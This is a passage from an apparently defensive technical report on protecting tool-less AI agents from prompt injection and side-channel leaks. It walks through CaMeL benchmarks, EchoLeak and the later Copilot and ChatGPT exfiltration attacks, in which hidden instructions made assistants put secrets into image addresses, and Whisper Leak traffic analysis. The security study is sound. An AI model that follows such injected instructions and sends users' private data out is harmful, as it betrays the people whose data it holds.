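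The stranger's address would therefore trigger an approval request. Tom's real address would too if it weren't on the maintainer's trusted list, because the labels record where a value came from, not whether it is correct. She has to spot the wrong address herself, and people who approve nearly every request, as Claude Code's users do, may miss it. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, which the CaMeL paper lists among the system's limitations.

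A side benefit is privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's machine. The company that provides the larger, privileged model then sees the request but not the documents.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) wrote that their approach, CaMeL, "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Newer measurements support the security claim but show a major drawback. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with five models on 57 AgentDojo tasks covering banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. They first counted how many tasks were completed without an attack, then tried 389 combinations of task and attack, using injections adapted to each defended agent.

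| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks successful, no defence | Attacks successful, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 52.4% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 34.7% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.5% | 38.6% | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 40.4% | 1.8% | 0.5% |

CaMeL kept attack success below 2% with every model, but it lowered the task completion rate by 25 to 51 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the measured benefit was small, since few attacks succeeded even without a defence. But AutoDojo made only a limited number of attempts to find injections that worked, so others might succeed against the undefended model. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how an attacker words an injection, as long as its policies are correct.

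The loss varied by task and model. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each completed as many travel tasks with CaMeL as without it, but Haiku's completion rate on the Slack tasks dropped from 95% to 24%. The Slack tasks may be harder to plan in advance because every request leaves something for the agent to find in the messages, while most of the travel requests state every detail. This can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o-mini fell from 65% to 10% on the travel tasks.

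There is less evidence about software work. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) notes that CaMeL's evaluation covered web and email agents but no coding. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that includes GitHub tasks, because it would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks. They add that in tests by AgentDyn's creators, CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) argues that planning first suits programming badly because programmers repeatedly run the code, look at what failed and change the plan.

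### One sealed agent per file

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a simpler special case of the Dual LLM pattern for jobs with many documents. They named it after map-reduce, a programming method that processes each item separately (map) and then combines the results (reduce). A separate sealed agent reads each document and returns a short answer in a fixed form.

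One of their examples is an assistant that searches a user's files. The user asks it to find all tax-related PDFs and move them to a desktop folder called Taxes. An attacker may have written some of the files and chosen their names. Even if the assistant's shell allows only commands for finding and moving files, an injected instruction could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

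With the map-reduce pattern, the assistant could handle the request as follows:

1. A controlling model reads only the user's request. It writes the question "Is this document about tax?" and the rule that every file with the answer "yes" goes into Taxes.
2. An ordinary program lists the PDF files and numbers them, so the controlling model never has to see names that an attacker may have written.
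3. For each file, the program starts a new sealed agent and gives it the question and the text of that one file.
4. The program accepts "yes" or "no" and treats any other answer as "no".
5. The program moves the files for which the answer was "yes".

Suppose the folder holds three PDF files, one of them hostile:

| File | Contents | Answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A tax return | Yes | Moved to Taxes |
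| 2 | Recipes | No | Stays where it is |
| 3 | An advert with a hidden instruction to copy every file to a shared drive | Whatever the attacker can get the model to write | Moved to Taxes at worst |

File 3 can't change how the other two files are handled, because the agents that read those files never received it. Its author could have gotten the same result by writing a document that was actually about tax.

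The last step in this example needs no model. In another of their examples, the assistant looks for invoices and a model then writes an email to the accounts department. The program must make sure the answers passed to that model cannot contain instructions, for instance by accepting only a number.

The method needs a model call for every file. It also doesn't suit questions that require reading several documents together, such as whether one invoice corrects another.

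### False answers from a sealed agent

None of these designs guarantees that the quarantined model's answer is true. A false answer in the file search leads to a misplaced file, but other tasks depend more heavily on the answer. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a tool that ranks job applicants, in which a sealed agent reads each CV. Hidden text in a CV could make the agent report many years of experience that the applicant doesn't have. The text cannot directly lower other applicants' scores, but the employer may still interview the wrong person.

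False text can also reach people other than the user. Kim and colleagues point out that if a user asks an agent to search for news and email someone a summary, an attacker's web page can put false information or a phishing link into the email. The recipient sees a message from someone they know. A sealed agent that drafts a reply may also hide private material in the draft if the prompt included any.

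The maintainer could have this problem if an agent with no tools labels bug reports and a script closes those labelled "duplicate". A stranger who wants a security flaw to stay unfixed could comment on someone else's report of it, with text that makes the agent choose that label. The script would then close the report.

Having the model select passages instead of writing its own text rules out some false answers. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest this for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. The model finds the relevant parts of the official leaflet, and the program displays them unchanged. Everything the reader sees then comes from the leaflet, but a manipulated model could still leave out a warning.

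### How much information an answer can carry

Restricting the form of an answer limits how much a stranger can influence the next step. It also limits how much the answer can reveal about anything private in the prompt. If a sealed agent must choose one of *k* options, its answer carries at most log₂ *k* bits, where one bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. Let X be the private data or the injected text, and let Y be the answer:

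```
I(X; Y) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ k
```

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees it, which is greatest when all *k* options are equally likely. I(X; Y) is how much the answer reveals about X, and it cannot exceed H(Y).

If each answer is one of *k* labels, a series of *n* answers has kⁿ possible outcomes, so it carries at most log₂(kⁿ) = n log₂ k bits. With eight labels, each answer carries at most three bits, and a hundred answers carry at most 300.

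| Form of the answer | Most it can carry |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or unclear | 1.58 bits |
| One of eight labels | 3 bits |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | 9.97 bits |
| Free text of exactly 1,000 bytes | 8,000 bits |

A thousand bytes is a paragraph or two of English. An ordinary summary of that length carries far less than 8,000 bits of information, but a model under a stranger's control could carry more by writing something other than ordinary English. If the length can vary, it carries information too.

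In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) apply the limit to bug reports in a design from Amazon. A program gives the report to a new agent without project files or network access, and asks whether it describes a new fault in the parser, the part of the software that interprets its input. The program accepts "yes", "no" or "unclear", and counts every other reply, error or timeout as "unclear". Reporting errors separately would add a fourth option. The limit of 1.58 bits also assumes that the time the agent takes reveals nothing. Eisenach and colleagues add that the limit doesn't ensure that the answer is right.

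The limit applies to each answer, so an attacker can learn more by asking repeatedly. Suppose every prompt includes a private file with a random 128-bit key, and the maintainer's script publishes the labels. In the worst case, each report could make the agent reveal three bits of the key through its choice of label, and the attacker would have the whole key after 43 reports. Limiting the number of reports would slow this down, and keeping the key out of the prompt would prevent it.

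A few bits of output can also do serious harm. If one of the eight labels makes a script publish a new release, a stranger needs to get that label only once. Before connecting labels to a script, the maintainer should check what would happen if a stranger chose each one.

Restricting the type of answer is not always enough. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes letting the quarantined agent pass on only certain types of data, including whole numbers and true-or-false values. A true-or-false value cannot contain an injected command. A whole number with no upper limit is also unlikely to work as a command, but it can encode text of any length, including a secret, so the program should limit the number's range. For email addresses, a format check is not enough because it accepts the attacker's address as readily as Tom's.

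### What a restricted answer leaves out

Eight labels are enough to sort reports, but the maintainer can't learn from them how to reproduce a crash. She could ask for several restricted fields, such as one of 20 released versions, one of 10 components, and whether the program crashed. These fields allow 400 combinations, or about 8.6 bits, which is often enough to send a report to the right person. They still omit anything she didn't anticipate, such as the stranger's remark that the crash happens only after a daylight-saving change.

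Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find the same loss in other tools. A shopping assistant that reduces each product review to fixed categories misses whatever the categories don't cover. A coding assistant that sees third-party software only as a strict list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters, loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

Twin Agent is a compromise between labels and free text. In its programming version, one agent reads the bug report but cannot change anything, while a second agent edits the code without seeing the report. The first agent follows the second one's progress and sends it short hints about what to do next. A program cuts off or blocks hints over a length limit, and a detector screens them for injected instructions. Hu and colleagues report that the design prevented injection attacks while the agents could still do most of their work.

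Its protection depends on their observation that successful injections against the newest models tend to be long. This is a weaker guarantee than a fixed list provides, since someone may find a shorter injection that works. A hint can also do damage without containing a command, since a few words are enough to send the second agent to the wrong file or recommend a harmful fix.

The maintainer can combine two forms of answer. Her script can receive a label from a fixed list, while the free-text summary goes only to her screen. The summary is stored under a reference so that no agent with tools reads it, and the program that displays it should not load any images or links it contains.

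## EchoLeak: when displaying the answer sends data out

A model without a web tool can still cause a web request if the program that displays its answer loads images, and an image's address can carry data from the prompt. In 2025, researchers showed that they could extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot this way, and they named the flaw EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed it, but the original team and other researchers found similar leaks in Copilot in 2026.

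### The flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant in Microsoft's office programs and a different product from GitHub's Copilot CLI. Before it answers a question, it searches the user's mailbox, files, internal websites and chats, and adds relevant material to the prompt. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how his team at Aim Labs exploited this. Leaving out the steps that got past Microsoft's filters, the attack worked as follows:

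1. The attacker sent an employee an email that contained instructions for the model.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material, so the model received both in one prompt.
3. The model followed the instructions. It chose the most sensitive item in its context and wrote it into the address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser displayed the answer and requested the image.
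5. The request went to a Microsoft service from which the page could load images. That service fetched the attacker's address, and the attacker's server recorded the data in it.

The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything, which is why Ravia calls the attack "zero-click". The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the earlier conversation and every document Copilot had retrieved.

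*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a later case study, points out that Copilot could not send emails by itself. The model only wrote text, and the browser and the Microsoft service made the requests. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, the agent had a web browser and visited the attacker's address itself, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Removing the web tool would have stopped ShadowLeak but not EchoLeak.

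Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft said in its 11 June advisory, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), that users needed to do nothing and that nobody had exploited the flaw. Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database lists it at 7.5. Microsoft's score is higher because it includes possible damage beyond the flawed component and a slight effect on data integrity, and the database's score includes neither (GCVE, 2025). Microsoft classed EchoLeak as a failure to neutralise special elements in output that another component uses. That category fits the last two steps of the attack, in which other software acted on the model's finished text.

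Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application that causes concrete damage. Willison (2025) saw it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In the version he describes, the data leaves when the user clicks a link.

### What carries over to a sealed agent

A sealed agent cannot retrieve documents as Copilot could, so a stranger who manipulates it can obtain only what somebody else has put in the prompt. EchoLeak's method of sending data out still applies in full, because the model only had to produce text.

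Getting the attacker's text into the prompt is even easier with a sealed agent. In EchoLeak, the attacker had to write an email that Copilot would retrieve when the employee asked a question, but here the maintainer puts the stranger's bug report in the prompt herself.

Suppose the maintainer also pastes in a server log that contains a password, and a script displays the summary on an internal web page. The page renders Markdown, which uses ordinary punctuation to mark headings, links and images. A hidden instruction in the report leads the model to end its summary with an image whose address includes the password. When she opens the page, her browser requests the image from the stranger's server, which sends the password there even though the deny-all configuration worked as intended.

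### The condition for a leak

A stranger can steal a secret through a sealed agent's answer if all three of these hold:

1. The prompt contains the secret, or something that depends on it.
2. The stranger can influence the answer.
3. A display or a later program acts on the answer in a way that the stranger can observe.

Let S be the secret, P the prompt, Y the answer and O what the stranger observes. As before, the random numbers that the model uses must be independent of the secret and the prompt. If the display has no access to the secret except through the answer, then:

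```
I(S; O) ≤ I(S; Y) ≤ I(S; P)
```

I(S; O) measures how much the stranger's observation O reveals about the secret S. As shown earlier, the answer reveals no more about S than the prompt does. Displaying the answer can lose information about S but cannot add any, so I(S; O) is zero if the prompt reveals nothing. It is also zero if the program does nothing with the answer that the stranger can observe, even when the answer contains the whole password.

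A secret can leak by accident when only the first and third conditions hold. Without any hostile instruction, a model may repeat the password in a summary, and a script may post that summary in public. The second condition, the stranger's influence, matters because it lets the stranger choose which secret the model repeats and where the browser sends it.

Even when the prompt contains no secret, an image request reveals to the stranger when somebody opened the summary, and it may also reveal the reader's network address.

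The inequality does not apply to a program that can read the secret itself, such as the second agent with tools described earlier. Another example is a script that runs whatever command the model suggests for reproducing the crash, because the script gives the model a shell that isn't on any tool list.

### Comments, logs, terminals and scripts

The third condition depends on where the answer goes. The table assumes that the stranger has influenced the answer.

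| Where the answer goes | How the secret could reach the stranger | Must it be in the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| Web page or chat window | The program loads an image or previews a link | Yes |
| Public comment | The stranger reads it | Yes |
| Log | The stranger reads a public log, or a web-based log viewer loads an image | Yes |
| Terminal | The user opens a link | Yes |
| Saved document | Another service visits an address in it | Yes |
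| Script that runs the answer | By any route open to the script | No |

The GitHub Action findings showed that a public comment can leak data without an image or link. Turning off images on the maintainer's screen doesn't prevent this, because the stranger can read the text.

Logs are easy to overlook because the answer may pass through several of them. A script might show the summary safely in a terminal while a monitoring service stores the same text and displays it to other readers as a formatted page.

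An ordinary terminal does not fetch images from web addresses, which makes it one of the safer places to read an answer. But many terminals make addresses clickable, and some interpret control codes in the text, which can hide a line or change the clipboard's contents. A program that prints a model's answer should remove those codes first.

A script can turn the model's text into a command even if nobody intended to run anything. For example, it might insert the model's suggested title for a bug report into a shell command without quoting it properly. The script should pass the title as data that the shell never interprets, and should never execute code from an answer on a machine with access to keys.

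### Similar leaks in 2026

In *SearchLeak* (June 2026), the security company Varonis described a related leak in Copilot's search feature for businesses. The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. The link contained instructions that made Copilot search the victim's email and put what it found into an image address.

Microsoft's safeguard turned formatting in the answer into harmless text, but Copilot applied it only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it requested the image before the safeguard ran. The page could load images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and a Bing feature then made Bing's servers fetch the attacker's address. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it.

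The EchoLeak team, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more attacks on 3 December. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, describes them as zero-click, like the original. All began with an email, and they used different ways out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*:

- Copilot put private data in an image address, and Bing passed it to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed this on 15 November.
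- Copilot created a file that contained such an address, and Microsoft's background services visited it. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Microsoft fixed it on 11 November.
- Copilot ran Python code that sent the data out directly, although its sandbox was supposed to block network traffic. Microsoft fixed this on 17 September.

The first attack has almost the same structure as EchoLeak, so the flaw had persisted or returned more than a year after the original fix. The second matters for any sealed agent whose answers end up in shared files. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* notes that the background services could send the data even after the chat had ended, so closing the window would not stop them. A sealed agent cannot run code, so the third attack applies only if a script runs the code for it.

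Cato knew of no affected customers. Its researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Their findings are good evidence that fixing one route does not close the others. But the findings cover a single product, and Cato sells protection against such attacks, so it is hard to judge from them how common the flaw is elsewhere.

### Defences at the display

The simplest defence is to show the answer as plain text, so that the program displays an image's address without requesting the image. The Claude Code command described earlier prints to a terminal, so the maintainer already has this protection. She loses it if she pastes the summary into a program that formats Markdown. On a web page, the program has to neutralise formatting before any of the answer reaches the browser. Varonis draws the same lesson from SearchLeak, where the safeguard took effect too late.

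A display can also keep headings and tables but load no images and preview no links. Data can then leave only if the reader clicks a link. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the reader may be unable to see what a link contains. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that hid data from the user's inbox in a clickable link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024, five months after a researcher discovered it. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its assistant Amazon Q for Business by not rendering links.

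The maintainer can test her own displays by putting the address of a harmless image, hosted on a server she controls, in a made-up summary. If she uses a slightly different address for each program that receives the summary, the server's log will show which programs requested the image. She should check the log again the next day, because background services may fetch the image later.

Restricting the sites a page can contact can fail as a defence if a permitted site forwards requests elsewhere. A web page can give the browser a content security policy, a list of sites from which it may load images and other material. Copilot had one, but in EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the first ReLeak attack, a permitted Microsoft service passed the request to a site that was not on the list. Reddy and Gujral expect a strict policy to stop an attack like EchoLeak, but they ran no experiments. Varonis advises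 operators to look for any permitted site that fetches addresses supplied by others. A page that needs no outside images can avoid the problem by permitting none.

Stopping the model from composing new addresses is not enough either. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) also describes ZombieAgent, an attack that gave ChatGPT a ready-made address for each letter, each digit and the space. ChatGPT sent out the data one character at a time by choosing among these addresses. ZombieAgent involved an agent connected to other applications, but the same encoding would work with images in a sealed agent's answer if the display loaded them.

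The maintainer's program can exclude addresses by checking each answer against a schema, a formal description of the fields and values that an answer may contain. If the schema allows only a label from a fixed list, the program rejects any answer that contains an image address. A schema with a free-text field gives much less protection, since an image address is valid text. Even a valid label can carry a few bits of information or trigger the wrong action, as described earlier.

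Searching free text for dangerous parts is less reliable than using a fixed list. In 2025, Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed some ways of writing them. Reddy and Gujral also suggest scanning answers for passwords and unusually random strings. A scanner may miss a secret that the model has split up or rewritten, and confidential details such as a customer's name or an unannounced price do not look like passwords or random strings.

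Keeping secrets out of the prompt removes the first condition, so it works even if the display loads every image. The maintainer can replace the password in her server log with a placeholder before she pastes it. If she cannot recognise everything sensitive in the log, she can give the log and the stranger's report to two separate sealed agents. The agent that reads the report then has nothing private to reveal, and the one that reads the log never receives the report's instructions. The log could still contain instructions from other strangers, because server logs often record text that visitors send.

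Separating the two also means that neither agent can tell her whether the error in the log matches the crash in the report, which may have been why she pasted them together. Reddy and Gujral recommend a similar separation for Copilot, which would answer from internal sources by default and use outside emails only when the user asks for them. If she needs one agent to compare the log with the report, she should read its answer as plain text and keep it away from scripts and public pages.

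## Whisper Leak: what network traffic reveals about a prompt

An agent with no tools usually still runs on a provider's servers, so its prompt and answer travel over the internet. Encryption hides the text from anyone watching the connection, but not the size and timing of the packets that carry it. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or used only packet sizes and timing to tell whether a user had asked a model about a particular topic.

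### What the provider and a network observer can see

Suppose a stranger privately reports a security flaw to the maintainer, and she has a sealed agent summarise the report while she is on a café's Wi-Fi. The provider receives the whole prompt as readable text, because the model couldn't process it otherwise. That includes any password in a server log she has pasted in.

OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes encryption of stored data and a zero-retention API option for organisations that qualify. Anthropic has a similar arrangement that also covers its prompt cache. These measures reduce the harm from a later break-in, but the text still has to reach the provider.

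Someone watching the café's network sees much less. The connection uses TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, so the observer can record when each packet passes, how big it is and which way it is going, but cannot read it. TLS preserves the size of the text almost exactly:

```
size(encrypted) = size(text) + constant
```

An answer that arrives in one piece gives the observer a single number. But most services stream their answers, sending each token (a word or part of a word) or small group of tokens as soon as the model generates it. The observer gets a long series of sizes and time gaps, which depend on the wording of the answer and how fast the model produced it. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of responses and infer the topic of 53%, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

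### The Whisper Leak experiment

McDonald and Bar Or assumed an observer who can record traffic but not decrypt or change it, such as an internet provider, a government agency or another customer in the café. The observer wants to pick out conversations about one topic, the legality of money laundering. The researchers tested 28 models as follows:

1. They sent each model 100 versions of a question about the topic, 100 times each, and up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, once each. Random extra spaces made every request different, so that caching would not affect the timing.
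2. They recorded the encrypted responses and extracted the sizes and the gaps between them.
3. For each model, they trained three kinds of classifier on the sizes, the gaps or both.
4. They tested the classifiers on 20 versions of the question that had not been in the training data.

Precision is the share of the classifier's flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that it flags. The study's main score, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would score about 50% here.

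The best classifier scored at least 98.0% for 13 of the models and above 97% for 17. (The paper's text puts all 17 above 98%, but its table doesn't support this.) The score was 91.2% for Claude 3 Haiku and lowest for Amazon's Nova Lite, at 71.2%. For most models, sizes alone worked about as well as sizes and gaps together.

### False alarms in realistic traffic

Few conversations are about money laundering, so even a low rate of false alarms could outnumber the correct results. McDonald and Bar Or therefore projected their results onto traffic with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about the topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at 20% recall, and for eight of these it was also 100% at 50% recall. Claude 3 Haiku's precision was 100% at 5% recall but only 2.3% at 10%, which means more than 40 false alarms for every correct result.

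The figures of 100% are less solid than they look. If *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier flags by mistake, then:

```
precision = r / (r + 10,000 f)
```

For four models, precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to exactly 10.5% at 50% recall. The formula gives 10.5% if the classifier wrongly flagged one of 2,343 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. A precision of 100% therefore probably means it wrongly flagged none in a test of about that size. But the Wilson interval used earlier for clean test runs would still allow a true error rate of up to 0.16%, which would reduce precision at 20% recall to about 1%.

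Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a shorter account of the study, also cautions that these figures are projections from limited data. The experiment is strong evidence that a topic can leave a recognisable pattern in encrypted traffic, but weak evidence that an observer could search a whole country's traffic without too many false alarms to handle. An observer who already suspects one person has fewer conversations to check and can tolerate more mistakes.

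### From topics to text

A Whisper Leak classifier predicts whether a prompt is about one particular topic and does not recover the prompt's wording. The observer has to choose the topic in advance and train the classifier on traffic from the same model. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), the success of such classifiers depends directly on whether the prompt appears in the training data.

The test was also fairly easy because the unrelated questions ranged from rainbows to job interviews. The results therefore don't show whether a classifier could tell money laundering from tax evasion. McDonald and Bar Or also didn't test long documents such as bug reports, or conversations with several turns, which they expect to reveal more.

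In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) claim to recover approximate versions of whole conversations. They sent many prompts to the application the victim used and recorded the traffic. They then looked for recorded conversations whose traffic resembled the victim's, and had a language model write text that fitted both those examples and the lengths observed in the victim's traffic.

This worked well on answers about legal clauses from DeepSeek's own chatbot, which sent one token per packet. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reconstructed text had a character-level similarity of 0.90 to the real answers, compared with 0.42 for the retrieved examples. With GPT-4o's API, which groups tokens, the reconstructed text reached only 0.49.

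The overall success rate of 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because Zhang and colleagues counted any result with at least 50% similarity as a success. The medical prompts all followed a set form, so the retrieved examples already scored 0.94 for similarity in meaning to the victim's prompt. The full attack raised this score to 0.96 at most.

A maintainer who sends every report to a model with the same published instructions would similarly help an observer. The observer could run old public reports through the same model and learn what the traffic looks like. The traffic from a private report of a security flaw might resemble that of earlier public security reports.

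### Padding, batching and unstreamed answers

A provider can add random text to each piece of an answer (padding), send several tokens together (batching), or insert fake packets. McDonald and Bar Or measured all three defences with GPT-4o mini, which was highly vulnerable to the attack and unusually hard to protect with these defences. They tested padding on Microsoft's live service and simulated the other two on recorded traffic.

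| Defence | Score without it | Score with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | 97.5% | 92.9% | Slightly more data |
| Batches of five tokens | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
| No streaming | Not tested | Not tested | The user waits for the whole answer |

These reductions are more useful than they look, because an attack can have a high score and still be imprecise. In the projection above, one model with a score of 93.4% had a precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall. Microsoft considers that, with its padding, the attack is no longer a practical risk. In the simulation, sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most other models. But Alibaba's Qwen models already sent more than four tokens at a time, and the classifiers still scored 99% on them.

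OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, after McDonald and Bar Or had collected their data. Some other providers declined to act or did not reply. According to OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, its API adds a field of random characters to each piece of a streamed answer by default, and developers who trust their network can turn this off to save bandwidth.

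Anthropic was already batching tokens, probably for reasons other than security. Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic's chatbot used both padding and batching, while its API used only batching. Claude Code gets its answers through the API, so the maintainer can't assume her traffic is padded, though Anthropic may have changed this since 2025.

Padding also protects only the connection it is applied to. If the maintainer's web page receives a padded answer and passes it on to a colleague's browser token by token, someone watching the second connection sees the original lengths. Zhang and colleagues built a chatbot with this weakness and identified which of ten topics a conversation was about in 92% of medical cases and 89% of legal ones.

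Padding every token to the same size does not fully solve the problem either. Many providers speed up generation by having a small model guess several tokens ahead and a larger one check them. The number of correct guesses affects how many tokens go into each packet. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) used this variation to identify prompts and responses with more than 50% accuracy, even with padded tokens.

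Microsoft advises worried users to turn off streaming or use a VPN, an encrypted tunnel through another company's servers. A script that calls the API directly can request the whole answer at once. Claude Code may still receive the answer as a stream even when it prints it only at the end. A VPN hides from the café which service the maintainer is using, but the VPN company can observe the traffic instead.

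### A larger benchmark in 2026

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested whether traffic reveals the kind of task a user has set. They sent each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten small open models, for 60,000 interactions in total. The prompts fell into six categories, including summarisation, code generation and logical reasoning.

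Using only the model's responses, the classifier chose the right category 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. The paper's abstract gives 76.7%, which does not match its detailed results. Removing packet sizes from the data lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and removing timing lowered it by about 7, so hiding only one of them would have left the classifier far more accurate than random guessing.

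The size of the request alone identified the category 51.7% of the time, mainly because summarisation prompts include the text to be summarised and so are much longer. Padding a streamed answer doesn't hide the size of the request. An observer who sees the maintainer upload a lot of text and receive a short answer can reasonably guess that she asked for a summary, even if the answer isn't streamed.

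The models ran on the researchers' own server, so these results do not show how well commercial providers' defences work today. The classifier also had an easier task than a real observer would, because every prompt belonged to one of six known categories and the start and end of each exchange were known.

Agents with tools reveal more because they call the model repeatedly. Pouryousef and colleagues also recorded teams of two to five agents and identified, with about 85% accuracy, which of ten kinds of task a team was doing. Without the size data, they still reached 54% to 59% accuracy from the timing pattern of the calls. A sealed agent that answers one prompt in one response doesn't produce such a pattern.

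### Timing differences from shared prompt caches

A provider's prompt cache can reveal information to someone who isn't watching the network. If a new prompt starts with text that the provider has recently processed, the answer starts sooner. When customers share a cache, one of them can send a guess at the start of another's prompt and check whether the answer starts sooner than usual.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) reports that 8 of 17 providers showed signs of caching and that 7 of those 8 shared a cache among all their customers. For Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the audit found sharing only within an organisation. Anthropic or OpenAI must have shared a cache among all customers for some other model, because only one of the eight providers had no such cache. OpenAI's *API Prompt Caching* and Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* now state that different organisations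 do not share caches. If so, a stranger can't use the cache to test guesses about the maintainer's prompts on either service, but a colleague in the same organisation might be able to.

Researchers are still working on defences for caches that customers do share. *Mirage* (2026) describes one that delays answers to suspicious requests so that they take as long as uncached answers.

### Why tool settings have no effect

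The leaks described earlier required a harness to run a tool call, another agent to follow an instruction, or a display to load an image, as in EchoLeak. With Whisper Leak, the model doesn't initiate the leak, and nothing has to act on its answer. The harness and the provider create the traffic simply by exchanging the prompt and the answer. A deny-all configuration can't prevent this, because a remote model can't work without that exchange.

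As with a displayed answer, if a secret affects the traffic only through the prompt, an observer can learn no more about it from the traffic than from the prompt itself. A GitHub token that never enters the prompt is therefore safe from this kind of observation. The only exception is the provider's API key, which the harness sends in an encrypted header, so the size of the request may reflect the key's length.

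A stranger might be able to make the traffic more revealing. *SkillWatermark* describes adding instructions to a prompt so that the resulting traffic carries information in a recognisable pattern. A stranger might in principle use this to extract private details from the rest of the prompt, but they would have to write the bug report and also watch the maintainer's connection, and few are in a position to do both.

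### Running the model locally

If the maintainer runs the model on her own computer, the prompt doesn't go to a provider or cross the café's network. She also no longer shares a prompt cache with other customers. But a local model can still follow a hostile instruction, and a web page that displays its answer can still load an image from the stranger's server.

Running the model on an office server removes the outside provider, but prompts and answers still cross the network. The models in Pouryousef and colleagues' benchmark ran on such a server, and their encrypted responses still revealed the type of task. To counter this, the maintainer would have to turn off streaming or pad the answers herself.

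A local model with web access also reveals its task through the sites it visits. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) found that research agents visited 70 to 140 domains. Using only the network addresses and the timing of the visits, the researchers recovered, by their own measure, over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in users' prompts. Removing the web tool prevents this. A sealed agent on the maintainer's own computer gives a network observer nothing to analyse, as long as the harness makes no connections of its own.

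The main obstacle is hardware. Zhang and colleagues used a machine with 96 GB of graphics memory to run models with up to 32 billion parameters. An ordinary laptop can run only much smaller models, which may miss details in a long or confusing bug report.

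## Closed-book tests: what a model remembers, infers and invents without tools

Removing tools also lets researchers test what a model can work out from its prompt alone. *Take It from Here* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this with coding agents that take over a project partway through. The model first reads the project's message history and a new request from the client, then states, without using tools, the requirements the finished work must meet. The researchers freeze this answer so the model can't revise it after seeing the code or test results.

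### A planning phase without tools

The study used 349 requests from 44 real projects, which covered software, Word documents and circuit boards. On average, 190 messages preceded each request. The prompt contained these messages, the request, instructions and a required format for the answer. The model had 15 minutes to produce a single response with three parts:

1. The earlier requirements that matter for the new request, and the messages that establish them.
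2. The state of each requirement just before the request, such as the date format the client had chosen.
3. A decision on whether there is enough information to go ahead. If there is, the model states each requirement as it should stand afterwards. If not, it lists questions for the client.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues only scored these answers, and the coding took place in separate runs. ReqMemBench, the benchmark they built from the study, links the two phases. If the model decides to go ahead, it gets its frozen answer back with the project files and coding tools.

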